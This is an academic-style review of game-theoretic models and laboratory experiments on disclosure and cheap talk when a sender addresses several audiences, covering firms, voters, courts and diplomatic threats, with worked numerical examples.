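In *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993), a firm knows its future dividend. According to Marra's account of the model, shareholders want to know it early so they can spread their spending evenly over two periods. The firm acts in their interest and would tell them the truth if nobody else were listening. But a potential competitor may enter the market after hearing good news, which would cost the firm a fixed amount. The firm may then say nothing useful or report only the range in which the dividend lies. Another equilibrium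 is unusual for cheap talk, because firms with better news disclose it exactly while those with worse news remain vague.

In Gigler's (1994) *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, the firm also has a reason to mislead investors. The firm knows how strong demand will be and needs to raise money by selling shares. It acts for its current owners, who want new investors to expect strong demand and accept a smaller share of the firm, but want a competitor to expect weak demand and produce less. Neither listener could believe the firm if it spoke to them privately, but the presence of each can make the firm credible to the other.

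The equations in Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, make it possible to work out an example. The market price is t minus the total output of the two firms, where t measures demand. If the competitor is certain that demand is T, it produces T/3. The firm knows the true t and chooses its own output to match, which gives it a profit of

(t − T/3)²/4.

Investors put in an amount K and expect a profit of T²/9, so they ask for a share of 9K/T². The current owners keep the rest. Gigler lets demand take any value in a range, but two values are enough to show the incentives. Suppose t is 9 when demand is weak and 12 when it is strong. The current owners then get the following amounts.

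| Capital raised (K) | Weak demand, truth | Weak demand, lie | Strong demand, truth | Strong demand, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 |

When the firm needs only 2, it cares more about the competitor than the share price and would call strong demand weak. When it needs 6, it cares more about the share price and would call weak demand strong. When it needs 4, the firm does better by telling the truth, whether demand is strong or weak. Investors can then believe a claim of strong demand because the firm would not invite the competitor to expand if demand were weak. The firm is honest whenever the amount it needs, K, is between 3.4 and about 4.5.

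With a continuous range of demand, the firm cannot credibly report the exact level, only an interval that contains it, as in Crawford and Sobel. Informative disclosure again requires K to be neither too small nor too large. Raghunandan explains that in the equilibrium with two intervals, the firm's reports of high demand become more precise and its reports of low demand become vaguer as it raises more capital.

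The two papers make different predictions because they use different assumptions about whether the firm wants to deceive investors. Newman and Sansing assume it doesn't, so the competitor's presence can only make the firm's disclosure less informative. The firm is then most informative when entry costs are very low, because it can do little to prevent entry, or very high, because it has little reason to fear entry. Gigler assumes the firm wants to inflate its share price, in which case it is most informative when the two audiences matter about equally to it. Gigler's assumption seems better suited to a firm that is about to sell shares, and Newman and Sansing's to one whose shareholders intend to stay.

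### Making lies expensive

People can often check a forecast later, and a sender who expects a penalty for a false one is no longer engaging in pure cheap talk. The penalty may grow with the size of the lie. Suppose the adviser who knows how serious a threat is speaks to a single minister who wants to spend 1/4 more than he would like. Without a penalty, she could learn nothing from him. Now suppose that the penalty for a false report is five times the square of the error. In one equilibrium, he understates every threat by 0.05, provided that he can report numbers slightly below zero. The minister adds the 0.05 back and learns the exact threat. He deceives nobody, but he keeps understating because she would add 0.05 to an honest report too and spend even more.

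A legal penalty may instead be a fixed amount. Let D be the expected penalty for a false statement, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of getting caught. Suppose first that the sender has to name one of the two states. If the receivers believe him, a lie now gets him −D instead of 0, so he is honest

- in private with Q if and only if v₁ + D ≥ 0 and v₂ + D ≥ 0;
- in public if and only if v₁ + w₁ + D ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ + D ≥ 0.

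In the subversion game, v is (10, 10) and w is (−15, −15). An expected penalty of 5 makes the sender honest in public, but it takes 15 to make him honest with R in private. If the authorities detect one lie in ten, the fine has to be at least 50 for a public lie and 150 for a private one. The public penalty can be smaller because the sender's interest in informing Q offsets part of his incentive to lie to R.

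These figures assume that the sender has to answer. If he can stay silent, even an enormous fine for lying only makes him like a sender with evidence, who can withhold the truth but not misstate it. The fine is still enough for the analyst, who can treat the managers' silence as a sign of a bad year. But in the subversion game the sender would say nothing, and R would have no reason to assume one state over the other, so she also needs a rule that makes him answer.

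The effect of a penalty for lying also depends on whether it applies to each lie or to each receiver misled. Under the "no communication" payoffs, with v = (−15, −15) and w = (−20, −20), if the sender had to answer, an expected penalty of 25 per lie would make him tell each receiver the truth in private. In public, a single lie would mislead both receivers and gain him 35, so he would lie. If the penalty applied to each receiver misled, the expected penalty for a public lie would be 50, and he would tell the truth.

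## Receivers whose decisions depend on one another

So far each receiver has ignored what the other does, and the sender has added up what the two responses are worth to him. But in an election, further votes are worth little or nothing to a candidate once he has a majority. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, shows that a sender who needs to persuade only part of his audience can be much more persuasive than one who needs everybody.

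### Persuading a bare majority

Suppose a politician knows whether he would be good or bad in office. Each of 101 voters will vote for him if she thinks he is more likely to be good than bad. They all start with the same prior probability, below 1/2, that he would be good, so without more information he loses. He can send each voter a private message, such as a targeted advertisement.

If he is good, he tells every voter so. If he is bad, he tells 51 randomly chosen voters that he is good and tells the other 50 the truth. The 51 hear the same message they would have heard if he were good, so they can't tell from it whether he is good or bad, while the other 50 learn that he is bad.

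A voter who hears "good" can't tell whether he picked her. But she was certain to hear it if he was good, and had only a 51 in 101 chance of hearing it if he was bad. If her prior probability that he is good is p, it rises to

p / [p + (1 − p) × 51/101].

This is above 1/2 if p is above 51/152, or about 33.6%. If there are n voters and he needs n₀ of them, the prior has to be above n₀/(n + n₀).

| Voters | Votes needed | Prior must be above |
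|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 11 | 6 | 35.3% |
| 101 | 51 | 33.6% |
| Very many | Just over half | 33.3% |

With a prior of 40%, hearing "good" raises a voter's belief to 57%, and the politician wins whether he is good or bad. He therefore has no reason to change what he says. He can tell 50 voters the truth and still win because he doesn't need their votes, and his honesty with them makes the favourable message credible.

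Each voter is better informed than if he said nothing. With a prior of 40%, a voter who hears nothing votes against him and is right 60% of the time. With the messages, she is right about 70% of the time. But the electorate as a whole does worse. Without the messages, it would always reject him and be right 60% of the time, but now it always elects him and is right only 40% of the time.

The messages have to be private because a public message gives all the voters the same belief. It persuades either everyone or no one, and the politician would always choose a message that persuaded everyone. Private messages also fail if the voters compare them. Suppose he is bad, and each of the 51 voters who heard "good" asks one other voter at random what she heard. About half of them will ask someone who heard "bad", which leaves him with about 25 votes.

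### How far the result extends

The same strategy works for other voting rules. Define the odds as the probability that the state is good divided by the probability that it is bad. With two states, Salcedo's condition is that a sender who needs n₀ of n receivers can multiply the odds by at most n/n₀ for those he needs. If he needs two thirds of the votes, he can raise the odds by half, so the prior has to be above 40%. A job applicant who needs only one offer from 20 firms can multiply the odds by 20. If each firm starts out 5% sure that he is suitable, he can raise that to 51% for one of them, whether or not he is suitable. If he needs all 20 offers, he can't raise the odds at all.

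Salcedo extends the result to any number of states and to receivers with more than two actions. If the sender needs fewer receivers than he can talk to, then at some priors he does better by talking to them privately than by saying nothing. The main results assume that the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, but the idea also works in a version of the Crawford and Sobel model in which the sender cares only about the n₀ highest actions. In Goltsman and Pavlov's model, receivers who are all biased in the same direction by more than 1/4 learn nothing from private messages. In Salcedo's version, however large the bias, a sender with a large enough audience can tell most receivers the state almost exactly and mislead the few whose actions he cares about.

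The result depends on the sender being indifferent to extra support. If the politician even slightly prefers a larger majority, then in the bad state he will tell all 101 voters that he is good, and none of them will have reason to believe him. The chair in the model of Du and colleagues fails to persuade anyone in private because she wants every vote. Salcedo's assumption is more natural when capacity is limited, as in one of the paper's examples, a coffee shop in a tourist area that can serve only so many customers and gains nothing by attracting more.

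This result also requires that voters not care who wins. In Salcedo's model, a voter's payoff depends only on the state and her own vote. Suppose instead that she wants the electorate to make the right choice. Her vote then matters only when the other 100 are evenly split. If the politician is good, they all vote for him, so her vote doesn't affect the outcome. If he is bad, exactly 51 people vote for him, and any one of them could defeat him by switching. A voter who hears "good" should therefore vote against him, even though she thinks he is probably good, because her vote can change the outcome only if he is bad.

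The politician could deceive 52 voters instead of 51, so that no single vote was decisive. But if other voters had a small chance of making mistakes, one vote would still be far more likely to matter in a close election than in a unanimous one, so the same reasoning would apply. The strategy is therefore more dangerous to people who each make their own choice than to a committee whose members think carefully about how their votes combine.

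### When either body can say no

The number of approvals a sender needs can matter as much as what the receivers know. Suppose a company wants to sell a product that has a 40% chance of being safe, and two agencies will each approve it only if they think it more likely safe than not. If one approval is enough, the company can use the politician's strategy. If the product is safe, it tells both agencies so. If the product is unsafe, it tells one agency, chosen at random, that the product is safe and tells the other the truth. An agency that hears "safe" is then 57% sure and approves, so the company always gets at least one approval. If the company needs both approvals, it would always tell both agencies that the product is safe, and neither would believe it.

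Giving each agency a veto therefore stops the company from getting unsafe products approved, but it also keeps every safe product off the market. The agencies could prevent unsafe approvals without a veto if they shared what they heard, or if each took into account that its approval is decisive only when the other agency has refused.

Sometimes the sender wants only one of two receivers to act. Suppose a small state knows whether it faces an attack, and each of two allies will send a warship if she believes the threat is real. If it is real, one ship leaves the state 10 better off than no ships, but two would provoke a wider conflict and leave it 5 worse off. If there is no threat, any ship leaves it 5 worse off. The state would be honest with either ally if she were the only one listening. In public it would deny a real threat, because admitting the threat would bring both ships.

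Farrell and Gibbons showed that a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public. That result fails here because a second ship does the state more harm than good once the first is on its way. The state can still get what it wants by privately warning one ally, chosen at random, and telling the other that there is no threat. If the allies also wanted only one ship to go, the state could instead announce the threat publicly and name the ally who should respond. The allies would then resemble two firms deciding whether to enter the same market, a case that researchers have also studied in a laboratory experiment.

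### A veto holder who knows nothing

A body with the power to block a decision can affect what an adviser is willing to tell the person who makes it. *On Judicial Review in a Separation of Powers System* (Dragu and Board, 2015) shows that judicial review can make government policy more informed, even when the courts have no expertise in the subject. It also finds that the courts have an incentive to use their power in a way that respects expertise. Board and Dragu had earlier written a working paper called *Expert Advice with Multiple Decision Makers* (2008).

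The adviser and the minister from the Crawford and Sobel model can show how this might happen, though Dragu and Board do not use this example. Threats again range from 0 to 1. The minister wants to spend 1/4 more than the adviser does, which is just enough bias that she learns nothing from him.

Now suppose a court cuts any budget above 1 down to 1. The court never hears from the adviser and has no idea how serious the threat is. It knows only that no threat could justify spending more than 1 by the adviser's standard. If the adviser says "low" for threats below a cutoff c, the minister spends c/2 + 1/4. If he says "high", she spends 1, since she would like to spend more but can't. At the cutoff he must be indifferent, so

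c = ½ × [c/2 + 1/4 + 1],

which gives c = 5/6. The minister spends 2/3 after "low" and 1 after "high", where without the court she would have spent 7/6.

| | Adviser's expected loss | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No court | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| Court caps spending at 1 | 0.102 | 0.053 |

Even the minister gains from the cap on her spending, because it makes the adviser willing to tell her when a threat is serious. If he told her nothing, she would spend 3/4 and the cap would never apply.

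A stricter court could easily do harm. With a cap of 0.6, the adviser would still give her some information, but her expected loss would be 0.103, higher than with no court and no information. The court must also enforce the cap every time. If the minister could sometimes get around it, the adviser would again have reason to play down serious threats.

### Compromises that need two sides

Two governments in a dispute can each block a settlement, and each may be willing to compromise only if the other is. Economists call such decisions strategic complements, meaning that each side gains more from an action if the other takes it too. Levy and Razin (2004), in *It takes two*, combine strategic complements with private information to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. In their model, a dispute is most likely to end peacefully if both sides are democracies. If only one is, peace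 is not necessarily more likely than between two non-democracies.

A much simpler example produces the same pattern. Suppose each government is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to compromise, and only it knows which. The two decide at the same time. A willing government gains 1 from compromising if the other does too, and loses 2 if the other doesn't. Without information about the other government, it expects to lose at least 0.5 by compromising, so it refuses.

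Suppose also that a democratic leader has to tell voters at home the same thing he tells the foreign government, and that he would lose more by misleading the voters than he could gain abroad. His word is then credible to both, as in one-sided discipline. If both leaders are in this position, they can settle whenever both are willing, which is one time in four. If only one leader is in this position and he is willing to settle, his opponent learns this, but he doesn't know whether she is willing, so he won't risk a compromise. She can work this out, so she won't compromise either, and his honest message doesn't help them settle.

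The example assumes that the leaders are credible, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Voters may want to hear that their leader will never give way, and then speaking to them in public makes it harder for him to tell the other side that he would. The example also relies on the governments moving at the same time. If the opponent, willing or unwilling, had to act first, the democratic leader could wait and respond to what she did.

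### Threats in public and in private

Leaders who make threats also speak to two audiences, but the usual theory of public threats is not about cheap talk. In that theory, a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down is punished at home. This penalty, known as an audience cost, makes the threat credible because it gives him a reason to carry it out. A private threat carries no such penalty, so on this view leaders have to make their threats in public to be believed.

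Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds a domestic audience for the leader who receives the threat. She may also be punished at home if people see her give in. In the model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because secrecy makes it easier for her to yield.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the threatened leader would lose 4 by giving in and 10 by going to war. Giving in to a public threat also hurts her politically at home. A public threat commits the challenger completely, so she knows he will fight if she refuses. Challengers lose nothing by making threats in private, so even those who would never fight make them. A private threat therefore leaves her with only her prior belief about whether he would fight.

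| Chance that a private challenger would fight | Her political price for yielding in public | Response to a private threat | Response to a public threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Yields (4 is less than 5) | Yields (9 is less than 10) |
| 50% | 7 | Yields (4 is less than 5) | Refuses (11 is more than 10) |
| 30% | 5 | Refuses (4 is more than 3) | Yields (9 is less than 10) |

In the top row both threats work, even though she fully believes only the public one. In the middle row she knows that refusing a public threat will lead to war, but yielding would be even worse for her, so secrecy prevents a war that both sides would rather avoid. In the bottom row she refuses the private threat because it is probably a bluff, but three times in ten the challenger goes to war, which a public threat would have prevented.

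So publicity helps when the threatened leader doubts the challenger, and secrecy helps when she believes him but would be hurt too much by being seen to give way. This differs from subversion in Farrell and Gibbons's model, where a private conversation works because it conveys more information. Here the private message conveys less information, or none, and works because it makes yielding less damaging to her. Judging secrecy only by whether it keeps the peace misses a drawback, which is that she sometimes gives in to a challenger who would have backed down.

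Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada, which ended in 1903. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) discusses Kurizaki's explanation of why private threats work alongside Ann Sartori's, in which states avoid bluffing because they need a reputation for honesty in later bargaining. On Sartori's account, a private threat can be credible even if the other side doesn't care about avoiding embarrassment.

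*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in hypothetical crises. Both public and private threats made the country seem more resolute, and public threats did so slightly more. This fits the usual theory, but it isn't evidence against Kurizaki, who agrees that private threats are less credible. The experiment didn't test his main claim, that leaders are more willing to give in when nobody is watching. Its respondents were also members of the public, who don't receive private threats.

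Political scientists Eric Min and Azusa Katagiri, who used computational methods to study a large collection of declassified documents, stress the importance of private diplomacy. But leaders may not always be able to choose secrecy. Writing about possible direct talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, Min and Katagiri warn that talks that begin at the highest level are less likely to stay truly private, so the leaders are more likely to posture than to discuss anything of substance.

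The question is hard to settle with historical evidence. Gill and Spirling point out that theories of secret communication are much easier to propose than to test, and that researchers don't even know which subjects diplomats tend to discuss in private and which in public. The private threats that historians find may also be a poor sample, because if a secret threat worked and both sides kept quiet about it, there may be no record of a crisis.

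## What happens in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set what a sender knows and what he would gain by lying, which archives rarely show. Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's model on 48 Princeton students, in four sessions of 12. For 18 rounds a computer paired each sender with one receiver, and for another 20 it grouped each sender with two. It drew new groups and new roles every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

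A virtual coin toss determined the state. Only the sender saw the result, and he then had to send the message "Heads" or "Tails", which could be false. Each receiver chose between two actions, and a summary screen showed the group what had happened. A receiver earned between 40 and 80 cents for each correct choice, and the students left with $24.80 to $33.20 each, including $10 for turning up.

The students played six games with one receiver. Battaglini and Makarov combined these games in pairs to make five games with two receivers, one for each case from full communication to no communication. They could then compare how a sender treated a receiver who was alone with how he treated her when a second receiver was also listening. The figures below come from their 2010 working paper.

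### One listener

Two measures describe the results: how often the message was true, and how often the receiver chose the action that would be right if it were true. Both should be 100% in an honest equilibrium. In a babbling equilibrium both should be about 50%, even if the sender always says "Tails", because with a fair coin the message will be true half the time.

| What the sender wants from the receiver | True messages | Receiver acts on the message | Predicted for both |
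|---|---|---|---|
| The right action (worth 10 points to him) | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| The right action (worth 25) | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| The wrong action (worth 15) | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| The wrong action (worth 20) | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Always the action that suits tails | 43% | 81% | 50% |
| Always the action that suits heads | 63% | 85% | 50% |

When the sender's and receiver's interests agreed, almost all senders told the truth and almost all receivers believed them. When their interests conflicted, senders in three games out of four told the truth somewhat more often than the theory predicts. Earlier experiments with one receiver had found the same tendency.

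Receivers were wary of a sender who always wanted them to be wrong but trusted one who always wanted the same action from them. The second kind is probably more common outside the laboratory, since it includes the firm that wants a high rating in any year. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that this sender's motive is harder to spot. In one of the two states, he and the receiver want the same thing, so a receiver who checks only that state will see no conflict.

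### Two listeners

In the two-receiver games, the sender had to send both receivers the same message. As before, in one-sided discipline and subversion, Q is the receiver the sender would inform honestly in private, and R is the one he would like to mislead.

| Case | True messages | Q acts on the message | R acts on the message | Predicted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
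| One-sided discipline | 92% | 97% | 17% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 94% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 80% | 22% | 69% | 50% |
| No communication | 56% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

Mutual discipline worked almost perfectly. Senders told the truth 43% of the time to Q alone and 63% of the time to R alone, but 94% of the time to both together. The receivers' trust rose much less, because it was already high. They benefited from the senders' greater honesty. If they trusted true and false messages equally often, Q would have chosen correctly about 46% of the time in private and 90% in public, and R about 59% and 87%.

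One-sided discipline also made senders more honest. They told R the truth 72% of the time when she was the only receiver and 92% of the time when Q was listening too. Subversion reduced honesty towards Q, as the theory predicts, but only from 97% to 80% rather than to the predicted 50%.

The small stakes may explain why subversion did so little damage. A sender in that game gained only 5 points (20 cents) by lying if both receivers believed him, and a mild dislike of lying could easily outweigh that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether senders would stay so honest if a lie were worth a great deal. This doubt applies less to the honesty under mutual discipline, where the truth paid 10 points more than a lie when both receivers believed it. Larger payoffs in the same proportions would strengthen the reason to be honest.

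Battaglini and Makarov compare each two-receiver game with both of the one-receiver games that make it up, for ten comparisons in all. Senders behaved as predicted in all ten and receivers in eight. The receivers' score overstates how well they fit the theory, because the theory predicts no change in six of the ten comparisons, and a small experiment can easily fail to detect a change. The same problem applies to senders, whose honesty fell from 72% to 56% between one of the private games and the "no communication" game. This counts as no change because the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

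The other four comparisons are more informative.

| Comparison | Sender's honesty, alone → in public | Receiver's trust, alone → in public | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q under subversion | 97% → 80% | 97% → 22% | Down |
| R under one-sided discipline | 72% → 92% | 56% → 17% | Up |
| Q under mutual discipline | 43% → 94% | 81% → 95% | Up |
| R under mutual discipline | 63% → 94% | 85% → 92% | Up |

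Senders moved in the predicted direction in all four, by statistically significant amounts. Receivers did so in only two, and in one of those they went far past the predicted 50%. The tests probably overstate how certain the smaller differences are, because they treat every decision as independent although the same 48 students made all of them. The one-receiver games always came first, so some of the change may reflect practice.

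### Acting against a true message

A receiver who ignores the message will still match it about half the time by chance. R matched it only 17% of the time under one-sided discipline, and Q matched it only 22% of the time under subversion. These receivers were responding to the message, usually by doing the opposite, although it was true 92% of the time in one game and 80% in the other.

On these figures, R chose correctly about 22% of the time under one-sided discipline and earned an average of 3.3 points. She would have earned 7.5 by tossing a coin and 13.8 by believing the sender. Under subversion, Q also earned about 3.3 points, but would have earned 5 by tossing a coin and 8 by believing the sender.

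Battaglini and Makarov suggest that receivers pay too much attention to their own relationship with the sender and partly ignore the other receiver. This correctly predicts the direction of R's error under one-sided discipline. She sees that the sender wants her to be wrong, but fails to notice that he can't mislead her without also misleading Q. But if she had ignored Q entirely, she would have acted on his message 56% of the time, as she did when alone with the same sender.

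The explanation fails altogether for Q under subversion. The sender wants Q to be right, and she believed him 97% of the time when she was the only receiver. If she had ignored R, she would have kept believing him. Instead she trusted him far less than R did, although he wanted to mislead R. Battaglini and Makarov describe the first receiver's behavior as consistent with equilibrium in every game, but 22% is far from 50%.

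Q's behavior would make sense if she thought one step ahead. Under subversion, a sender who expects both receivers to believe him gains by lying, so a receiver who expects him to lie should reverse the message. The same reasoning would lead R to reverse the message under one-sided discipline, but only if she ignored Q, since a sender who considers both receivers has no reason to lie there. On this account, Q must have given the other receiver a lot of weight and R almost none. Yet the same students played both roles, and no single way of reasoning seems to explain both results. Such an explanation would also have to account for why R acted on the message 69% of the time under subversion, when she should have reversed it for the same reason as Q.

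The senders' behavior under subversion is also puzzling. Four in five of their messages were true, even though, given the receivers' reported responses, a lie would have earned the sender about 18 points and the truth only 7.

The analysis may instead have counted the wrong action as "acting on the message" for these two receivers. The true figures would then be 83% for R and 78% for Q, and a sender under subversion would have earned 12.5 points whether he lied or not. Nothing in the working paper indicates such a mistake, and the results on learning count against it. R's errors became less frequent, which under reversed coding would mean that she trusted an honest sender less and less. But until somebody repeats these two games, the 17% and the 22% are weak evidence about how real audiences behave.

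### Does experience help?

Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the one-receiver games, where people made few mistakes from the start. In the two-receiver games mistakes became rarer over time, and fell fastest among receivers who would go wrong if they considered only their own relationship with the sender. R under one-sided discipline is the main example.

The study measures mistakes as the gap between the predicted probability of an action and what a player did, and the regression estimates imply that each decision was scored separately. Where the theory predicts 50%, every decision then counts as exactly half a mistake, whatever the player does. The finding that people make more mistakes in games of conflict is therefore built into the measure, which also cannot detect learning in the subversion game. The evidence of learning comes from the games with an honest equilibrium.

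According to the regression, R's average error rate across the two kinds of discipline in those games fell from about 61% in the first round to 27% in the last. She made few errors under mutual discipline, so most of the remaining errors must have come from one-sided discipline, where she was probably still going against the message about half the time after 20 rounds. Battaglini and Makarov's claim that deviations tend to disappear with experience is too optimistic given these estimates.

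Some people may be honest or trusting by temperament. In the abstract of their 2014 published version, Battaglini and Makarov report evidence that some subjects are systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers. In the working paper, they classify 38% of students in the two-receiver games as truthful senders both with and without a conflict of interest, compared with 10% in the one-receiver games. But each student sent fewer than three messages, on average, in the two-receiver games with a conflict of interest, and someone choosing messages by coin toss would quite often tell the truth two or three times in a row.

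An official who deals with the same companies for years has far more practice than these students, and has colleagues to consult. But her problem is harder, because the students could see the payoffs and she can't. The experiment shows how people respond when they know exactly what the sender stands to gain, not how well they could work this out from the outside. A receiver who can't work it out can't tell one-sided discipline from subversion.

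### A weaker effect

A second experiment on the same theory gives less support to the idea that a public announcement disciplines the sender. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) found that public communication disciplined the sender more than private communication did, but the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts.

The analysis uses the level-k model, which assumes that people reason a limited number of steps ahead. In the usual version for cheap talk, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes him. A level-1 sender chooses the message that is best for himself if the receiver believes everything, and a level-1 receiver responds as well as she can to that sender. Each higher level adds another step of reasoning.

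Suppose that a sender always wants his only receiver to be wrong. At level 0 he tells the truth, at level 1 he lies, and a level-1 receiver therefore reverses whatever he says. A level-2 sender expects her to do that, so he tells the truth. An honest message can therefore come from a level-0 sender, who hasn't thought about the game at all, or from a level-2 sender, who has anticipated the receiver's response. This is one reason a high rate of truth-telling in a game of conflict doesn't by itself prove that people dislike lying.

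Drugov and colleagues tested the same people under different forms of communication, so they could see how each person's reasoning changed. People reasoned fewer steps ahead when communication was public, which the researchers attribute to the greater complexity of thinking about two receivers at once. To the researchers' surprise, people reasoned further ahead when they spoke privately to two receivers than to one. The study also measured ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

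This suggests why discipline might be weak in practice, because it works only if the sender adds up how both audiences will react and the receivers know that he does. A sender who thinks about one audience at a time will sometimes tell a lie that hurts him more with the other audience than it helps him with the first. But shallower reasoning doesn't explain the strangest results from Princeton, where receivers took the message to mean the opposite of what it said. Receivers who reason fewer steps ahead should be more inclined to believe the message.

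In both experiments, speaking in public made senders more honest when their payoffs gave them reason to be, but the size of the effect differed. Battaglini and Makarov's senders came close to full honesty in both discipline games, so the prediction can hold almost exactly in a simple setting. Given the second experiment's result, it is unsafe to assume that it usually will.

### Rivals who hear the same announcement

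Receivers in both experiments could ignore one another's actions. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, studied a game in which two firms each decide whether to enter the same market. An incumbent knows whether the market is small, medium or large, each equally likely, and makes one public statement about it before they decide. Neither firm should enter a small market, only one should enter a medium one, and both should enter a large one.

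An entrant that stays out gets 4. If it enters, its payoff depends on the market and on what the other does.

| Market | Payoff if it enters alone | Payoff if both enter |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 3 |
| Large | 8 | 6 |

The incumbent loses 2 for each firm that enters, whatever the size of the market, so it always wants to say that the market is small. The theory predicts babbling. Everyone, including the incumbent, would be better off on average if the incumbent could be honest.

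Li and Peeters ran the experiment in 2012 with 216 students at Maastricht University, who played 50 rounds in groups of 12, with new partners and roles each time. The senders could talk in eight groups. The receivers had no information in five others and knew the size of the market in the remaining five.

| Message | Sent when small | Sent when medium | Sent when large | Receivers who then entered | Equilibrium entry, given these messages |
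|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 69% | 50% | 59% | 45% | 61% |
| "Medium" | 22% | 41% | 22% | 55% | 64% |
| "Large" | 10% | 10% | 19% | 81% | 100% |

The messages carried some information, since senders used each one most often when it was true. Li and Peeters estimate that senders behaved as if about 14% of them always told the truth and the rest ignored the state. Receivers responded to the messages, entering more often after hearing that the market was larger.

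Cheap talk made almost no difference to the outcome. The right number of firms entered 34% of the time with talk and 32% without it, compared with 80% when the receivers knew the state. Receivers earned 4.14 on average with talk, 4.11 without it and 4.69 when they knew the state. Talk helped significantly only in large markets, where both firms entered 31% of the time with it and 22% without it.

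Li and Peeters blame the receivers, who entered less often after every message than they would have in equilibrium, and suggest that they were too cautious. Participants in the talking groups described themselves as no more averse to risk than those with full information, so any such caution must have come from the situation. Both sets of participants were similarly unsure what the other entrant would do, but only those in the talking groups were also unsure about the market.

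The receivers were cautious, but that can't be the main reason talk failed. If they had entered at the equilibrium rates in the last column, the right number of firms would have entered about 35% of the time, hardly better than the 34% that Li and Peeters observed. The receivers would also have earned less, about 4.0 on average. Each entrant harms the other, so two firms that both hold back do better than two that both enter whenever it seems worthwhile. A single receiver could have gained by being bolder, but the gain would have disappeared if all of them had been.

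The messages contained too little information. When the market was large, senders called it small 59% of the time and large only 19% of the time. Even perfectly rational receivers would have entered small markets almost as often as large ones, so the experiment is better evidence that a few honest senders cannot make a public channel informative than that receivers fail to use good information.

About a quarter of the lies are hard to explain, because they overstated the size of the market, which encouraged entry and cost the sender money. Roughly three quarters of the students told at least one such lie, although about a third of them told most of these lies. Li and Peeters considered whether senders were taking revenge for earlier treatment. Of 202 such lies, however, only 13 came straight after the sender had lost money as a receiver because he was lied to, and only 18 came straight after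 he had earned less as a sender because receivers didn't believe him. Li and Peeters suggest that some senders may have overstated the market to avoid looking like selfish liars. Whatever the cause, these lies add noise that a receiver can't remove by working out the sender's interests.

Other lies helped the people they misled. When a medium market tempted both firms to enter, a sender who called it small made it less likely that both would, which raised the receivers' payoffs by 0.11 on average and his own by 0.42. Li and Peeters contrast their results with an experiment by Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter, in which the sender and the receivers all want the receivers to coordinate. There, a vague message can help everyone by hiding that one receiver has more to gain than the other. When receivers' decisions affect one another, counting true messages is a poor way to judge how well communication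 works.

### Letting the sender choose

In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, senders could not choose their channel or stay silent. They spoke to one receiver in the first part and publicly to two in the second. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a sender would speak to Q privately under subversion, or whether the receivers would infer something from his choice to meet privately.

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, let senders choose between public and private messages, but the game was not cheap talk. The sender commits in advance to a rule for making recommendations, and the receivers know the rule. He can mislead them in a particular case but can't lie about how often he does it.

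Two receivers decide whether to invest when conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Investing pays only in good conditions, and without further information they would not invest. The sender wants them to invest regardless. He always recommends it when conditions are good, and sometimes when they are bad. Under a public rule, both receivers hear the same recommendation. Under a private rule, only one of them is told to invest when conditions are bad, and neither sees what the other hears.

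If the receivers' investments are strategic complements, so that each gains more when the other invests, public messages should persuade better than private ones. With public messages, a sender can recommend investment to both receivers in 48% of bad cases and still leave them slightly better off for following his advice. With private messages, he can recommend it to each of them in only 34%. If the investments are strategic substitutes, so that each gains less when the other invests, the public figure falls to 23% and the private one stays at 34%, so private messages should persuade better.

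In the first of Ziegler's two experiments, a computer played the sender. With complements, public messages were more persuasive than private ones, as predicted, and the advantage was larger than expected. With substitutes, the two were equally persuasive, although private messages were predicted to work better. Receivers were less willing to follow private recommendations, and they expected the other receiver to be less willing too.

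Ziegler gives two reasons. A receiver who gets a private message has to think about what the other receiver may have heard, and this made people's responses more erratic. People also seem to dislike being singled out. Receivers who had followed bad private advice invested less afterwards, but those who had received the same bad advice publicly did not. Neither reaction appears in the theory, in which a private channel does not disadvantage the sender as long as the message is credible.

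Receivers were otherwise fairly shrewd. They followed between 78% and 90% of recommendations when the rule made doing so worthwhile, and 66% when it did not. In the second experiment, human senders replaced the computer, and receivers followed their recommendations only slightly less often.

These senders chose public messages in 55% of rounds, and more often when the receivers' investments were complements. They were much less scrupulous than senders in cheap-talk experiments usually are. The typical sender chose the rule that was best for himself and left the receivers almost no gain, and senders who chose a different rule tended to choose a more aggressive one. Perhaps people feel less guilty about a misleading rule that everyone can see than about a false statement. If so, the senders Battaglini and Makarov observed under subversion may have been honest because misleading a receiver required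 them to state something they knew to be false, and a sender who could choose his words or his channel might find it easier to mislead.

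## What AI developers tell which government bodies

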